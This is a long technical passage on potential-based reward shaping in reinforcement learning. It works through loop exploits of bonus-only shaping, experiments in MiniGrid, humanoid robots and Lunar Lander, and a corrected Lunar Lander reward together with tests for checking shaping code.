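The bicycle bonus has the general form max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)). It equals the rise in potential when there is one and zero otherwise. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this form as a control condition in their experiments on exact shaping, so we can see how an otherwise identical agent behaves with it.

Their agents had to cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one in MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation tasks. A line of wall or lava with a single opening lay in between, and its position changed between episodes. An agent had 324 steps. It earned between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, with more for arriving sooner, and nothing if it ran out of time or stepped into the lava. It had no memory and saw only a 7×7 area around itself. For each task, wall and lava, the researchers trained 10 agents with the control bonus, using the PPO algorithm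 with γ = 0.99 for three million steps. They had registered the conditions and statistical tests in advance.

They also proved that this bonus pays on every loop along which Φ varies. On any path that returns to its starting state, the changes in Φ add up to zero, so the total rise equals the total fall. Each of them is half the sum of the absolute changes. Since the bonus counts the rises and ignores the falls, one lap earns

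½ · Σ |Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)|

This is positive unless Φ is constant all the way round. A second lap earns the same amount again.

In the experiment, Φ was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, which is about 8.5 cells. Moving one cell straight towards the goal therefore earned about 0.118. Consider an agent standing right next to the goal early in an episode. By stepping in, it gets just under 1.1, bonus included. It could also step away, turn around, step back and turn around again, which takes six actions and earns 0.118. Repeated forever, this loop has a discounted value of up to

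0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

So the agent does better by never finishing, even with the goal one step away.

None of the 20 agents learned either task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the greedy policy, in which the agent always takes the action it rates most likely. The agents returned to an earlier state in every episode of one task and 99.7% of episodes in the other. In the episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells yields at most about 6.4 points in 324 steps, so the agents must have found longer loops, which waste fewer actions on turning.

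The tasks were not too hard for these agents. With a wall in the way, agents without shaping reached the goal on all the final test maps, and agents with exact shaping based on the same distance reached it on 97%. In the lava task, the control bonus made early training safer, with 7.7% of episodes ending in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping. This fits the explanation, since an agent that dies can't collect any more bonus.

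The study is a preprint that covers two small tasks, one algorithm and one set of training settings. These limits matter less for this result than for others, because the loops follow from the arithmetic and all 20 runs failed. The experiment doesn't show how quickly agents would find such loops in a larger task, where a rewarding loop may take longer to discover than the goal.

In Lunar Lander, a hovering lander's speed always varies a little because the engine is either on or off. While the lander sinks slowly, each step without thrust loses about 2.7 points for speed, and each step with thrust gains about 2. Under the actual reward, these changes cancel. If the code counted only the gains, hovering would earn a little over 1 point a step, which adds up to nearly 1,000 points by the time limit after subtracting the fuel penalty. A gentle landing in 247 steps would earn less than half of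 that.

### Rewards that lose the form by accident

Some designers now ask a language model to write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, had it write a shaping function in Python, and then trained PPO agents with it. They tested nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated-robot tasks, mostly with 10 training runs per condition. They didn't require the functions to be potential differences, and they point out that these rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, the functions need not include the discount factor and may contain penalties for standing still.

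On two of the easier tasks, the model's first attempt was worse than no shaping. Agents in a room with a strip of lava succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with it. In a small room with a key and a locked door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. The researchers found two common faults in the generated functions, "reward flooding", in which shaping reward piles up without the agent completing the task, and incorrect interpretations of the task's variables. Only flooding is directly related to the bonus not being a potential difference, so these drops can't all count as evidence against such bonuses.

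The generated rewards could also help a great deal. In a larger version of the key-and-door task, agents without shaping succeeded 2.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its function up to three times, after short training runs and automatic warnings about likely faults, and success rose to 97.6%. One warning appeared when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeeded, as would also happen with the looping MiniGrid agents. In another task, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%.

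It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. When the researchers put the same advice about common faults into the first prompt and corrected for multiple tests, revising showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. The results clearly did depend on which function the model happened to write. In the larger key-and-door task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated functions and only 0.3 between training runs.

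Wang and colleagues distinguish bonuses that an agent can collect at every step from those it can collect only once. A per-step bonus is riskier because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode. A one-time bonus, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, doesn't reward looping, but it may still change which route is best. If the agent needs the key to reach the goal, every successful episode includes the 0.2, so without discounting the ranking of those episodes stays the same. But if another route didn't need the key, the bonus would make the detour to collect it the better choice whenever the detour reduced the rest of the return by less than 0.2.

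A reward can also be a potential difference in its formula but not in the code. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents learn better if they start with sparse rewards and receive denser ones later, much as toddlers explore before they pursue goals. In their version of Lunar Lander, the "sparse" stage uses the standard reward, which already contains four shaping terms, and the dense stage adds a reward based on distance. They call the added reward potential-based and say it preserves the optimal policy.

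The paper's descriptions of the bonus don't agree. The algorithm adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at every step, which is exact potential-based shaping. For Lunar Lander, the table of rewards gives a condition, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) < 0.3, but no amount. According to the appendix, a lander within 0.3 units of the ground gets an additional potential-based reward "per frame".

If the bonus near the ground is a fixed amount per frame, the lander could collect it by hovering just above the ground. If the bonus is the exact potential difference, applied only below a height of 0.3, the agent could still exploit it by flying towards the pad below that height, climbing above it, flying back out and descending again. It would gain reward on the way in and lose none on the way back, as in the bicycle example. To guarantee that the optimal policy stays unchanged, the potential would have to be constant above 0.3, and the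 code would have to add the potential difference at every step, including those that cross that height.

The agents that switched at the best time averaged about 169 points, compared with about 143 for agents given only the standard reward and 140 for those given the dense reward throughout. These scores fit any of the three descriptions. Park and colleagues give a clearer rule for their Minecraft mazes. The agent gets 0.001 for moving closer to a nearby goal, and they withdraw the reward when the agent moves away.

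### Breaking the form on purpose

A bonus that changes the optimal policy is a problem only if the designer wanted to keep the old one. In *SALSA-RL*, Li and Maulik (2026) wanted the lander to hover so they could test whether instability in an agent's actions gives early warning of a crash. They removed the rewards for leg contact and landing, and moved the target of the distance term from the pad to a point at y = 0.2. They also set a 300-point penalty for crashing, leaving the screen or touching the ground, and added 0.2 points for every step the lander survived.

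Like the "healthy" reward in Walker2D, the survival bonus is not a potential difference. It is also small. After the fuel penalty, a hovering lander gains only about 0.03 points per step, or about 3 points in total if it hovers forever with γ = 0.99, the value Li and Maulik used. The larger crash penalty probably matters more. Without discounting, the fuel penalty for 1,000 steps of hovering is greater than the standard crash penalty but less than a 300-point one.

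The difference between the two kinds of reward also matters when people adjust the weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, split the Lunar Lander reward into eight features and asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose a weight for each. Their list separates changes between steps from what they call absolute rewards:

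| Features | Potential difference with γ = 1? | What determines the undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact | Yes | the first and last states |
| Side engine on, main engine on | No | the number of steps with the engine on |
| Crash, safe landing | No | how the episode ends |

A wrong sign has very different effects in these rows. Rewarding tilting instead of straightening up still adds nothing to the return of a flight that starts and ends upright, although it will mislead the agent during training. If the main engine has a weight of +0.3 instead of −0.3, hovering for 1,000 steps earns 172 points, and firing the engine more often than necessary earns even more.

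The participants tried to match the preferences of an expert who had compared pairs of video clips and cared most about landing on the pad. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to 15 of these pairs. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well the returns agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on this group's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test flights on average, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and the results varied widely within them. Participants who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average.

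If a safe landing counts anywhere, as it does in the standard code, the participants could express their main goal only through the distance feature. That feature is a potential difference, so it can express the goal only because the final potential stays in the return.

A bonus may also be too small to change the best policy. The 1999 proof of necessity by Ng and colleagues allows this, and a designer can sometimes estimate how large a bonus is too large. If the lander earns b points at every step for each leg on the ground, standing forever is worth 2b/(1 − γ), which must be less than the 100 points for coming to rest. The limit is b = 0.5 with γ = 0.99 and b = 0.05 with γ = 0.999, so 10 points per leg is too much by a factor of 20 or 200. Without discounting, a lander with 825 steps left would need b to be below about 0.06. This estimate rules out only one way of exploiting the bonus,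 and the designer has to consider others too.

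## What the guarantee does not say about learning

Policy invariance means that shaping does not change which policies are optimal. It does not determine how long an agent takes to find an optimal policy or how often it crashes before then. Shaping rewards are added to speed up learning, so the choice of potential matters even when the shaping reward follows the formula exactly.

### The potential as a first guess

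Wiewiora explained the effect of shaping on a learner by comparing two versions of *Q-learning*. This method keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and, after each step, moves one of them by a fraction of its error:

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

The first learner receives the base reward plus exact shaping. The second receives only the base reward, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Suppose both go through the same steps. If Q is the first learner's table, the second learner's error is

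r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

As in the proof from the Bellman equation, Φ(s') can move outside the maximum. The second learner's error is then r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), which is the first learner's error on the shaped reward. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, so they always differ by Φ(s).

The three-state lander shows this for a single step. With γ = 0.9, both learners descend from High to Low, and each corrects half of its error.

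| Descending from High | Learner with shaping | Learner that starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the step | 0 | −20 |
| Target | 11 + 0.9 × 0 = 11 | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Error | 11 | 11 |
| Estimate after the step | 5.5 | −14.5 |

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all common rules do this, including the usual rule of taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise. For tasks with a finite number of states, he recommends setting the initial estimates in the table and leaving the rewards unchanged.

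A potential is therefore a first guess at how much reward each state leads to. In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues recommended using the true optimal values as the potential. In the three-state task, these are 9 for High, 10 for Low and 0 for Down. With this potential, the shaped reward is 0 for descending and for landing gently, −5 for dropping and −1.9 for climbing back. Every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the agent no longer has to look ahead.

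Poor starting values can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time before the agent first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and the task has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and the agent then tries others.

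Lunar Lander's potential is a low estimate of the return. It is about −141 at the start, while a landing has a base return of about +70. But it still ranks states sensibly, which a table filled with one low number would not.

### From tables to neural networks

Lunar Lander has continuous positions and speeds, so its agents use neural networks instead of tables. A designer can't simply write Φ into a network's starting weights, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Wiewiora left this case open, but suggested that shaping may be more useful here than in a table, because the potential can be any function of the state, even one the agent's own representation can't express.

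His proof does carry over to one case, where the agent estimates Q by adding Φ(s) to the network's output f(s, a). If this agent learns from the base reward, its errors are the same as those of an agent that trains f alone on the shaped reward, so the two networks receive identical updates. Exact shaping is therefore equivalent to giving the network Φ in advance and training it to learn the correction.

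PPO instead trains one network to choose actions and a second, the *critic*, to estimate the value V(s) of each state. It updates the first network using the critic's errors, which indicate which actions turned out better than expected. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic in the shaped task outputs V(s) − Φ(s), every error is the same as without shaping. Once the critic has learned to subtract the potential, shaping no longer affects the agent's updates, so it can help only before then.

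The critic in Lunar Lander can learn this subtraction because its input includes every quantity in Φ. In the MiniGrid experiments, the potential depended on the agent's position on the whole map, but the agent saw only a small area around itself.

The benefit also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. From any state s, the discounted shaping rewards for the rest of a terminated episode add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. So if an agent judges each action by the full remaining return, exact shaping gives it no information about which action is better, although subtracting a well-chosen Φ(s) may make its returns less noisy.

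PPO uses a shorter horizon because it multiplies a prediction error k steps in the future by (γλ)^k, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.98, this weight halves about every 33 steps, or two thirds of a second in Lunar Lander. Over so few steps the potentials don't fully cancel, so an action that soon raises Φ looks better than one that lowers it.

### Adding a constant to the potential

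With exact shaping, an agent that stays in a state s receives

γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s)

The shaping reward for staying in the same state is (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when γ is below 1 and Φ(s) is negative. Lunar Lander's shaping term omits γ, so it doesn't currently reward hovering. If a designer added γ = 0.99, hovering at the starting height would earn 1.41 points a step, far more than the fuel penalty of about 0.17.

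A designer can change the shaping reward without changing the optimal policies by adding a constant c to Φ everywhere except at the end of the episode, where the potential stays at zero. The reward for each ordinary step falls by (1 − γ)c, and the reward for the last step falls by c. The discounted total over a terminated episode therefore falls by c, whatever the episode's length. With c = 141, hovering at the starting height would give no shaping reward, and with c = 241 it would give −1 point per step.

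The drawback is a lower reward on the final step of a successful landing. With zero potential at the end, the step on which the lander comes to rest at the centre of the pad gives 100 − 20 = 80 points. With c = 141, it gives −61. The total over the episode still favours landing, but an agent that lands for the first time receives a large penalty on the last step.

Müller and Kudenko worked out which constant suits a given learner. Suppose all estimates start at Q_init. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init. Ideally, this should happen when the action raises the potential and not otherwise. If ordinary steps have a base reward of r, the designer should shift every ordinary reward by

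b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

by adding the constant −b/(1 − γ) to the potential. Multiplying the potential by a larger number is not a substitute, because a potential that varies too much can outweigh the base reward on the final step.

Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. The first test used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25×25 grid. Starting all estimates at 1 or −1 kept the agent from learning the task within 100,000 steps. Starting them at zero led to fast but unstable learning, because untried actions looked exactly as good as optimal ones. Starting them 0.01 away from zero fixed the instability.

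The main experiments tested different values of b on three tasks, including Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, it has to rock a weak car back and forth to get out of a valley.

| Task and learner | Base reward per step | Potential rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Q-learning | 0, with 1 at the goal | being near the goal | only the predicted b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps |
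| Grid, Q-learning | −1 | being near the goal | the predicted b worked either very quickly or not at all |
| Cart Pole, DQN | +1 | an upright pole | b ≤ 0 was better than no shaping, and b > 0 nearly prevented learning |
| Mountain Car, DQN | −1 | speed | only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best |

For estimates that start near zero, the formula gives b = −1 in Cart Pole and b = 1 in Mountain Car, so the neural-network results agree with it at least in direction. In Cart Pole the exact value hardly mattered as long as it wasn't positive.

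The failures in the second row come from the final step. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, the formula lowers every potential by 20, which makes ending an episode very rewarding wherever the agent is. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the time limit too, and some of their agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time.

These main experiments all used an exponential version of the potential, 32^Φ, with Φ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Exact shaping can give small improvements the wrong sign, and the exponential version reduces this problem. With γ = 0.99 and a well-matched constant, it rewards any improvement larger than about 0.3% of Φ's range, whatever the current potential.

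### Two exact potentials in the same maze

The MiniGrid experiments also compared two potentials of the exact form: minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and minus the number of steps on the shortest path around the obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured learning by the area under the success curve (AUC), which is the success rate averaged over training and ranges from 0 to 1. They trained 10 agents per condition, some with a view of 7×7 cells and some with 5×5. The table shows the results for the lava task. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

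| Shaping | AUC, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 7×7 | AUC, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% | 0.44 | 18.7% |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.45 | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.79 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 and 0.34, and both differences were statistically significant. It also beat no shaping, though the difference was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to the AUC in this task.

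Agents without shaping learned to avoid the lava fairly soon, and most of their later failures were episodes that ran out of time. In 88% of those episodes, the agent never got through the opening in the lava. The shortest-path potential provides the information these agents lacked because it rises along the route through the opening, but the straight-line potential often rises towards the lava.

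Neither potential made early training safer. Stepping into lava, like any step into an end state, earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, this reward is about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. This doesn't make stepping into lava optimal, but an untrained agent reacts to the large immediate reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to discourage this by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. The AUC hardly changed, and early deaths stayed at 56.3%. A potential can't do much better here, because the agent loses 0.118 points when it moves next to the lava but then earns 0.118 more than before for stepping in.

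In the wall task, agents without shaping already did well, so there was little to gain. With the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.82. The shortest-path potential lowered it to 0.65, because 3 of its 10 agents went in loops and never learned the task. The drop to 0.65 was not statistically significant.

The researchers added 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty, but looping stayed about as common as before and two of 10 new agents still never learned the task. They tried this change because the offset effect seemed to explain the loops. The three agents that had failed earlier collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that ran out of time (2.51 to 2.77 points) than in those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

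The cause is unknown. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or the rescaling of rewards during training may interfere. The experiments tested neither explanation.

### Experiments with landing tasks

In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) removed most of the shaping reward from Lunar Lander. Their agent received +100 for landing, −100 for crashing, −0.3 for each step with an engine on and +10 whenever a leg touched the ground. They called this version "extremely challenging" and knew of no algorithm at the time that had solved it from scratch.

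Their own agent also relied on earlier training. They took 10,000 steps from a policy that already landed reliably or scored well under the shaped reward, and trained a network to group states in which that policy acted alike. Q-learning with a table of these groups then learned the unshaped task. It landed more than half the time after about 250 episodes and four times in five after 500. The agent no longer received the shaping rewards, but it benefited from them through the grouping, so the result doesn't show that an agent could learn the task without such guidance.

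A year earlier, in *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, Gaudet and Linares (2019) trained PPO agents for simulated landings on Mars and on asteroids. Their Mars lander started more than two kilometres up and had to touch down within 5 metres of its target at no more than 2 metres per second. A reward given only for success came far too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Gaudet and Linares knew the theorem and tried several potential functions "with no success".

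They switched to a target velocity for every position, which pointed at the landing site and shrank as the lander approached. At each step the agent lost points for deviating from this velocity and for using thrust. It also received a small constant reward, because the steady losses would otherwise have encouraged it to end the flight early. Lunar Lander would have the same problem if its reward at each step were Φ itself.

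This is weak evidence against potentials. Gaudet and Linares don't describe the ones they tried or give any results for them, so the problem may have been those particular functions. A designer could even build a potential from the target velocity, by setting Φ to minus the deviation from it and rewarding changes in Φ. That potential would favor a specific speed at each height, whereas Lunar Lander's potential penalizes speed equally everywhere.

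Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, kept Lunar Lander's shaping terms but used a program to search for weights that led to the fastest landings in the continuous-throttle version. The program could set the weights for distance, speed and tilt anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and the weight for leg contact from 0 to 100, while the fuel penalty and the ±100 for landing or crashing stayed fixed. It could also tune learning settings such as γ. Each search was allowed the equivalent of 133 full training runs for PPO or 80 for SAC. The table gives median landing times, presumably in simulation steps.

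| What the program tuned | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 273 | 208 |
| Reward weights | 287 | 175 |
| Learning settings | 265 | 194 |
| Both | 234 | 177 |

New weights alone made the SAC agents land about 16% sooner. These agents also did slightly better on the standard reward, with a median of 286 points instead of 276. For PPO, new weights gave 287 points when the search used only the average landing time, but 223 when it also penalized inconsistent landings.

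If the shaping were exact, new weights could only affect how well the agent learns. In the actual code, they also change the task, because the missing γ penalizes time spent at low potentials and the final potential stays in the return. Larger weights make both effects stronger. This may be why SAC (default γ of 0.99) gained more than PPO (default γ of 0.999), but the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

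Dierkes and colleagues also trained PPO agents on a fine grid, varying one weight and one learning setting at a time. The best distance weight depended strongly on the learning settings, and some weights gave poor results whatever the settings. The best tilt weight was mostly near zero, so the tilt term seems to do little for PPO. This is plausible because a lander that tips over usually loses points through the other terms.

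### The same terms as bonuses and as differences

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* directly compares the two ways of adding a shaping term to the reward. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. The base reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and effort. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. One group of agents received these terms as a bonus at every step, a second received only the changes in them, and a third received no shaping. Each group had ten training runs.

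Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher returns and slightly faster learning, but the researchers considered the gain marginal. Its final results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the per-step bonus and 2.03 without shaping. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

The clearest difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of one term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Agents rewarded for the change in a term performed about the same at every weight. Agents given a large per-step bonus pursued the bonus and ran worse. This was especially true when the bonus rewarded an upright body, because a running body has to lean and sway.

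These agents used the same inexact form as Lunar Lander. Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping reward because training was less stable with it, although PPO still discounted with γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. The effect should be small because the part that doesn't cancel is (1 − γ)Φ(s'), which is one hundredth of a per-step bonus with the same weight. Even at ten times the weight, it is a tenth of the original bonus. This probably explains much of the robustness, and it suggests that a designer can get most of the practical benefit without the exact formula.

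### Clipping and rescaling rewards

Even if the reward code is exact, the training code may alter the rewards before the agent learns from them. Some training programs *clip* rewards, for example by replacing any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. This protects the network from very large updates, but the potentials no longer cancel. The potential may rise in one large step, which the program clips, and fall back in several small steps, which it leaves unchanged.

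Clipping would badly distort Lunar Lander's reward by making hovering earn points. Before the fuel penalty, a hovering lander gains about 2 points on the 57% of steps with thrust and loses about 2.7 on the others, so its gains and losses normally balance. Clipping changes these rewards to +1 and −1, and the lander then gains 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 points per step. Clipping also removes the effect of the fuel penalty, because 2 − 0.3 is still above the limit of 1.

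Hovering for 1,000 steps would then earn about 140 points. Coming to rest would earn 1 point instead of 100. A whole gentle landing in 247 steps would earn roughly 40, so without discounting, the agent should hover.

Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But many programs divide by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, and this estimate changes during training. Suppose the lander enters a state with Φ = −100 when the divisor is 50 and leaves it when the divisor is 51. With γ = 1, the state contributes −100/50 + 100/51 ≈ −0.04 to the total instead of zero. The estimate settles as training goes on, so the error is largest at the beginning, when the agent relies most on shaping.

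Khabibullaev and Dandekar used this kind of rescaling in all their runs, so their shaping was exactly potential-based in the reward code but only approximately so in the rewards PPO received. Shaping also changes the divisor, because it affects how much the returns vary. The same reward for reaching the goal can therefore be scaled differently under each potential, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in learning to the potential alone.

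## Rewriting the Lunar Lander reward so that the guarantee holds

The Lunar Lander reward doesn't match the form the theorem requires, because it omits γ and replaces the shaping reward with ±100 on the last step. A few lines of code can fix both problems. But the fix also removes the potential left over at the end of an episode, which is the only incentive to land on the pad, so a designer should first add a reward for landing there to the base reward.

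The flags in *lunar_lander.py* stand at x = −0.2 and x = 0.2, so a simple base reward is:

- +100 for coming to rest with |x| ≤ 0.2, and nothing for coming to rest elsewhere
- −100 for crashing or leaving the screen
- the usual fuel penalty on every step, including the last

Here x is the position of the lander's centre, so a lander resting exactly at a flag has one leg outside. The theorem allows a stricter designer to narrow the range, or a more lenient one to reduce the reward for landings outside the flags, as Simmons and colleagues did.

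### The corrected reward

With Φ as in the original code and γ taken from the agent's settings, the whole reward is:

```
at the start of an episode:
    s = first observation

at every step:
    s', original, terminated, truncated = simulate(action)

    base = -0.30*m - 0.03*p
    if terminated and original == -100:
        base = base - 100          # crashed or left the screen
    if terminated and original == +100 and |x'| <= 0.2:
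        base = base + 100          # at rest between the flags

    if terminated:
        next_potential = 0
    else:
        next_potential = Φ(s')     # also when truncated

    reward = base + γ*next_potential - Φ(s)
    s = s'
```

When an episode terminates, the potential of the final state is set to zero, so the agent receives −Φ(s) on top of the base reward for that step. When an episode is cut off at the 1,000-step limit, the final state keeps its usual potential, and the agent has to bootstrap from that state's estimated value.

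This code can run as a wrapper around the unmodified task. The observation alone doesn't show how an episode ended, because the crash and rest conditions are flags inside the physics simulation, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) notes. The wrapper can instead get the outcome from the original reward, which is exactly −100 or +100 on a terminating step. It can compute the engine powers m and p from the action.

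The same paper reports that a neural network predicting the original reward from the current observation and action explained only 29% of the reward's variance. Adding the next observation and leaving out terminating steps raised this to 97%. The corrected reward also depends on both the current and next states, so a program that learns its own model of the task would do better to learn only the base reward and calculate the shaping from Φ.

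The designer is also free to improve Φ. For example, reducing the angle to the range from −π to π stops a full turn from lowering the potential by 628 points. With the original Φ, a lander that had turned once and then landed perfectly would get 708 points on its last step, because that step would return the 628 it had lost. The total would be correct, but an agent would have trouble predicting that last reward.

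The best measure of the trained agent is `base` alone. The undiscounted sum of exact shaping rewards can grow with the length of a flight, so a higher shaped score may only mean a slower landing. The Farama Foundation's multi-objective version already separates the outcome, the shaping and the fuel, although its outcome reward doesn't depend on the pad. Its two fuel entries range from −1 to 0, so they probably record engine power and need multiplying by 0.30 and 0.03. Asadi and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of flights that end in a successful landing.

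### Why a crash can earn points

Suppose the lander crashes from a state with Φ(s) = −120, for example by hitting the pad at 9 lengths per second. Ignoring fuel, its last reward is

−100 + 120 = +20

The agent gets 20 points for crashing. Over the whole episode this does no harm, as a comparison with a centred landing shows for γ = 1 and a starting potential of −141:

| Before fuel | Crash from Φ = −120 | Landing at the centre |
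|---|---|---|
| All steps before the last | +21 | +161 |
| Last step | +20 | +80 |
| Shaped return | 41 | 241 |
| Base return | −100 | +100 |

The landing is 200 points better than the crash on either measure. The crashing lander lost points by picking up speed, and the last step only restores those points.

An agent that judges by the last step would favor leaving the screen even more. A lander that drifts off the side at the starting height, at 2 lengths per second, gets about +113 for that step instead of the −100 in the original code. Nearly every lander that flies off the side gets a positive last reward, because the distance term alone is −100 at x = 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured more early deaths with exact shaping in their lava task, and an untrained lander could make the same mistake.

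Adding a constant c to Φ everywhere except at the end lowers every last reward by c, but no constant makes the last reward negative for the crash above, the sideways exit and a free fall onto the pad while keeping it positive for a centred landing. The landing's last reward stays positive only if c is less than 80. The crash's becomes negative if c is more than 20, so c = 50 gives −30 for the crash and +30 for the landing. However, c must be above 83 for the free fall and above 113 for the sideways exit.

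Multiplying Φ by a smaller number works better. At 40% of its current size, the free fall ends with −27, the sideways exit with −15 and the landing with +92. The guidance on ordinary steps also shrinks to 40%, but firing the engine to slow a fall would still earn more than the fuel penalty. An upside-down crash could still earn points, because its tilt penalty alone is 314 before scaling. Neither remedy changes which policies are optimal, so a designer can try several values and compare how often the agent crashes during training.

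### Three tests

Shaping code often contains small errors that don't stop an agent from learning, so it's worth testing before training. The tests below should use the rewards before any clipping or rescaling, and take γ from the agent's settings rather than from the wrapper.

One way to check the rewritten reward is to let the lander take random actions until the episode terminates, multiply each step's shaping reward by the matching power of γ, and add up the results. The sum must be −Φ(s_0), apart from rounding. For a motionless start at Φ = −141, the sum must be +141 whether the lander crashes or lands. The original code fails this test even with γ = 1, because its shaping rewards add up to about −42 in a free fall onto the pad. If an episode reaches the time limit, the sum must be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) instead.

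**The sum around a loop.** The lander almost never returns to exactly the same state, so this test uses made-up states and calls the shaping function directly. One possible loop is:

1. upright and motionless at y = 0.5, with Φ = −50
2. the same place, leaning by 0.4 radians, with Φ = −90
3. upright and motionless at y = 0.8, with Φ = −80
4. back to the first state

With γ = 1, the rewards are −40, +10 and +30, which add up to zero. A bonus that counted only gains would give 40. With γ below 1, the discounted sum around a loop of n steps must be (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), where s is the loop's starting state.

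To check the shaping, one can fly two policies from the same starts, such as the autopilot that comes with the task and a policy that never fires an engine, and calculate each one's discounted return with and without shaping. If the shaping is exact, both returns rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. From a motionless start with γ = 1, the autopilot should have a return of about 70 without shaping and the policy that never fires −100, a gap of 170. Exact shaping raises these returns to 211 and 41, which are still 170 apart. The original reward gives 231 and −142, a gap of 373.

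Both flights in a pair need the same random seed, because different pushes at the start change Φ(s_0) by up to about 100 points. Version 3 of the task is better for this test, since in version 2 identical settings could produce different flights. If a flight hits the time limit, the tester has to subtract γ^T Φ(s_T) from its shaped return before comparing.

The agent doesn't observe the ground heights, but the original theorem is about policies that see the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that a limited view doesn't weaken the guarantee. The shaping rewards cancel in every episode, so they also cancel for a policy that sees only part of the state.

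A weaker test is to check only that the best policy stays the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) does this for a task with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. It compares all four policies under four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward, and the same policy is best each time.

Their results nevertheless contain an error that the first test would have revealed. If the potential is 1 in every state except the end state, where it is set to zero, the best return should fall from 0.9 to −0.1. They report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is γ² × 1, the end state's potential discounted over two steps. The error didn't change the best policy because the task has only one end state, but it could in a task with a good ending and a bad one.

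### Repeated actions and a new γ

Many training programs repeat each action for several simulation steps and give the agent the sum of the rewards, which people call *frame skip*. The agent then discounts once per decision, not once per simulation step. If the shaping code runs inside the repetition, k steps from s_0 to s_k add up to

γΦ(s_k) − Φ(s_0) − (1 − γ)·[Φ(s_1) + ... + Φ(s_(k−1))]

The first two terms are correct. The rest doesn't cancel, and it is positive when the potentials are negative. With k = 4 and γ = 0.99, a lander hovering at the starting height gains an extra 4.2 points per decision and loses about 0.7 points for fuel. Hovering forever would therefore earn about 350 discounted points after fuel, far more than the +100 for landing, so this small mistake would make hovering the better policy.

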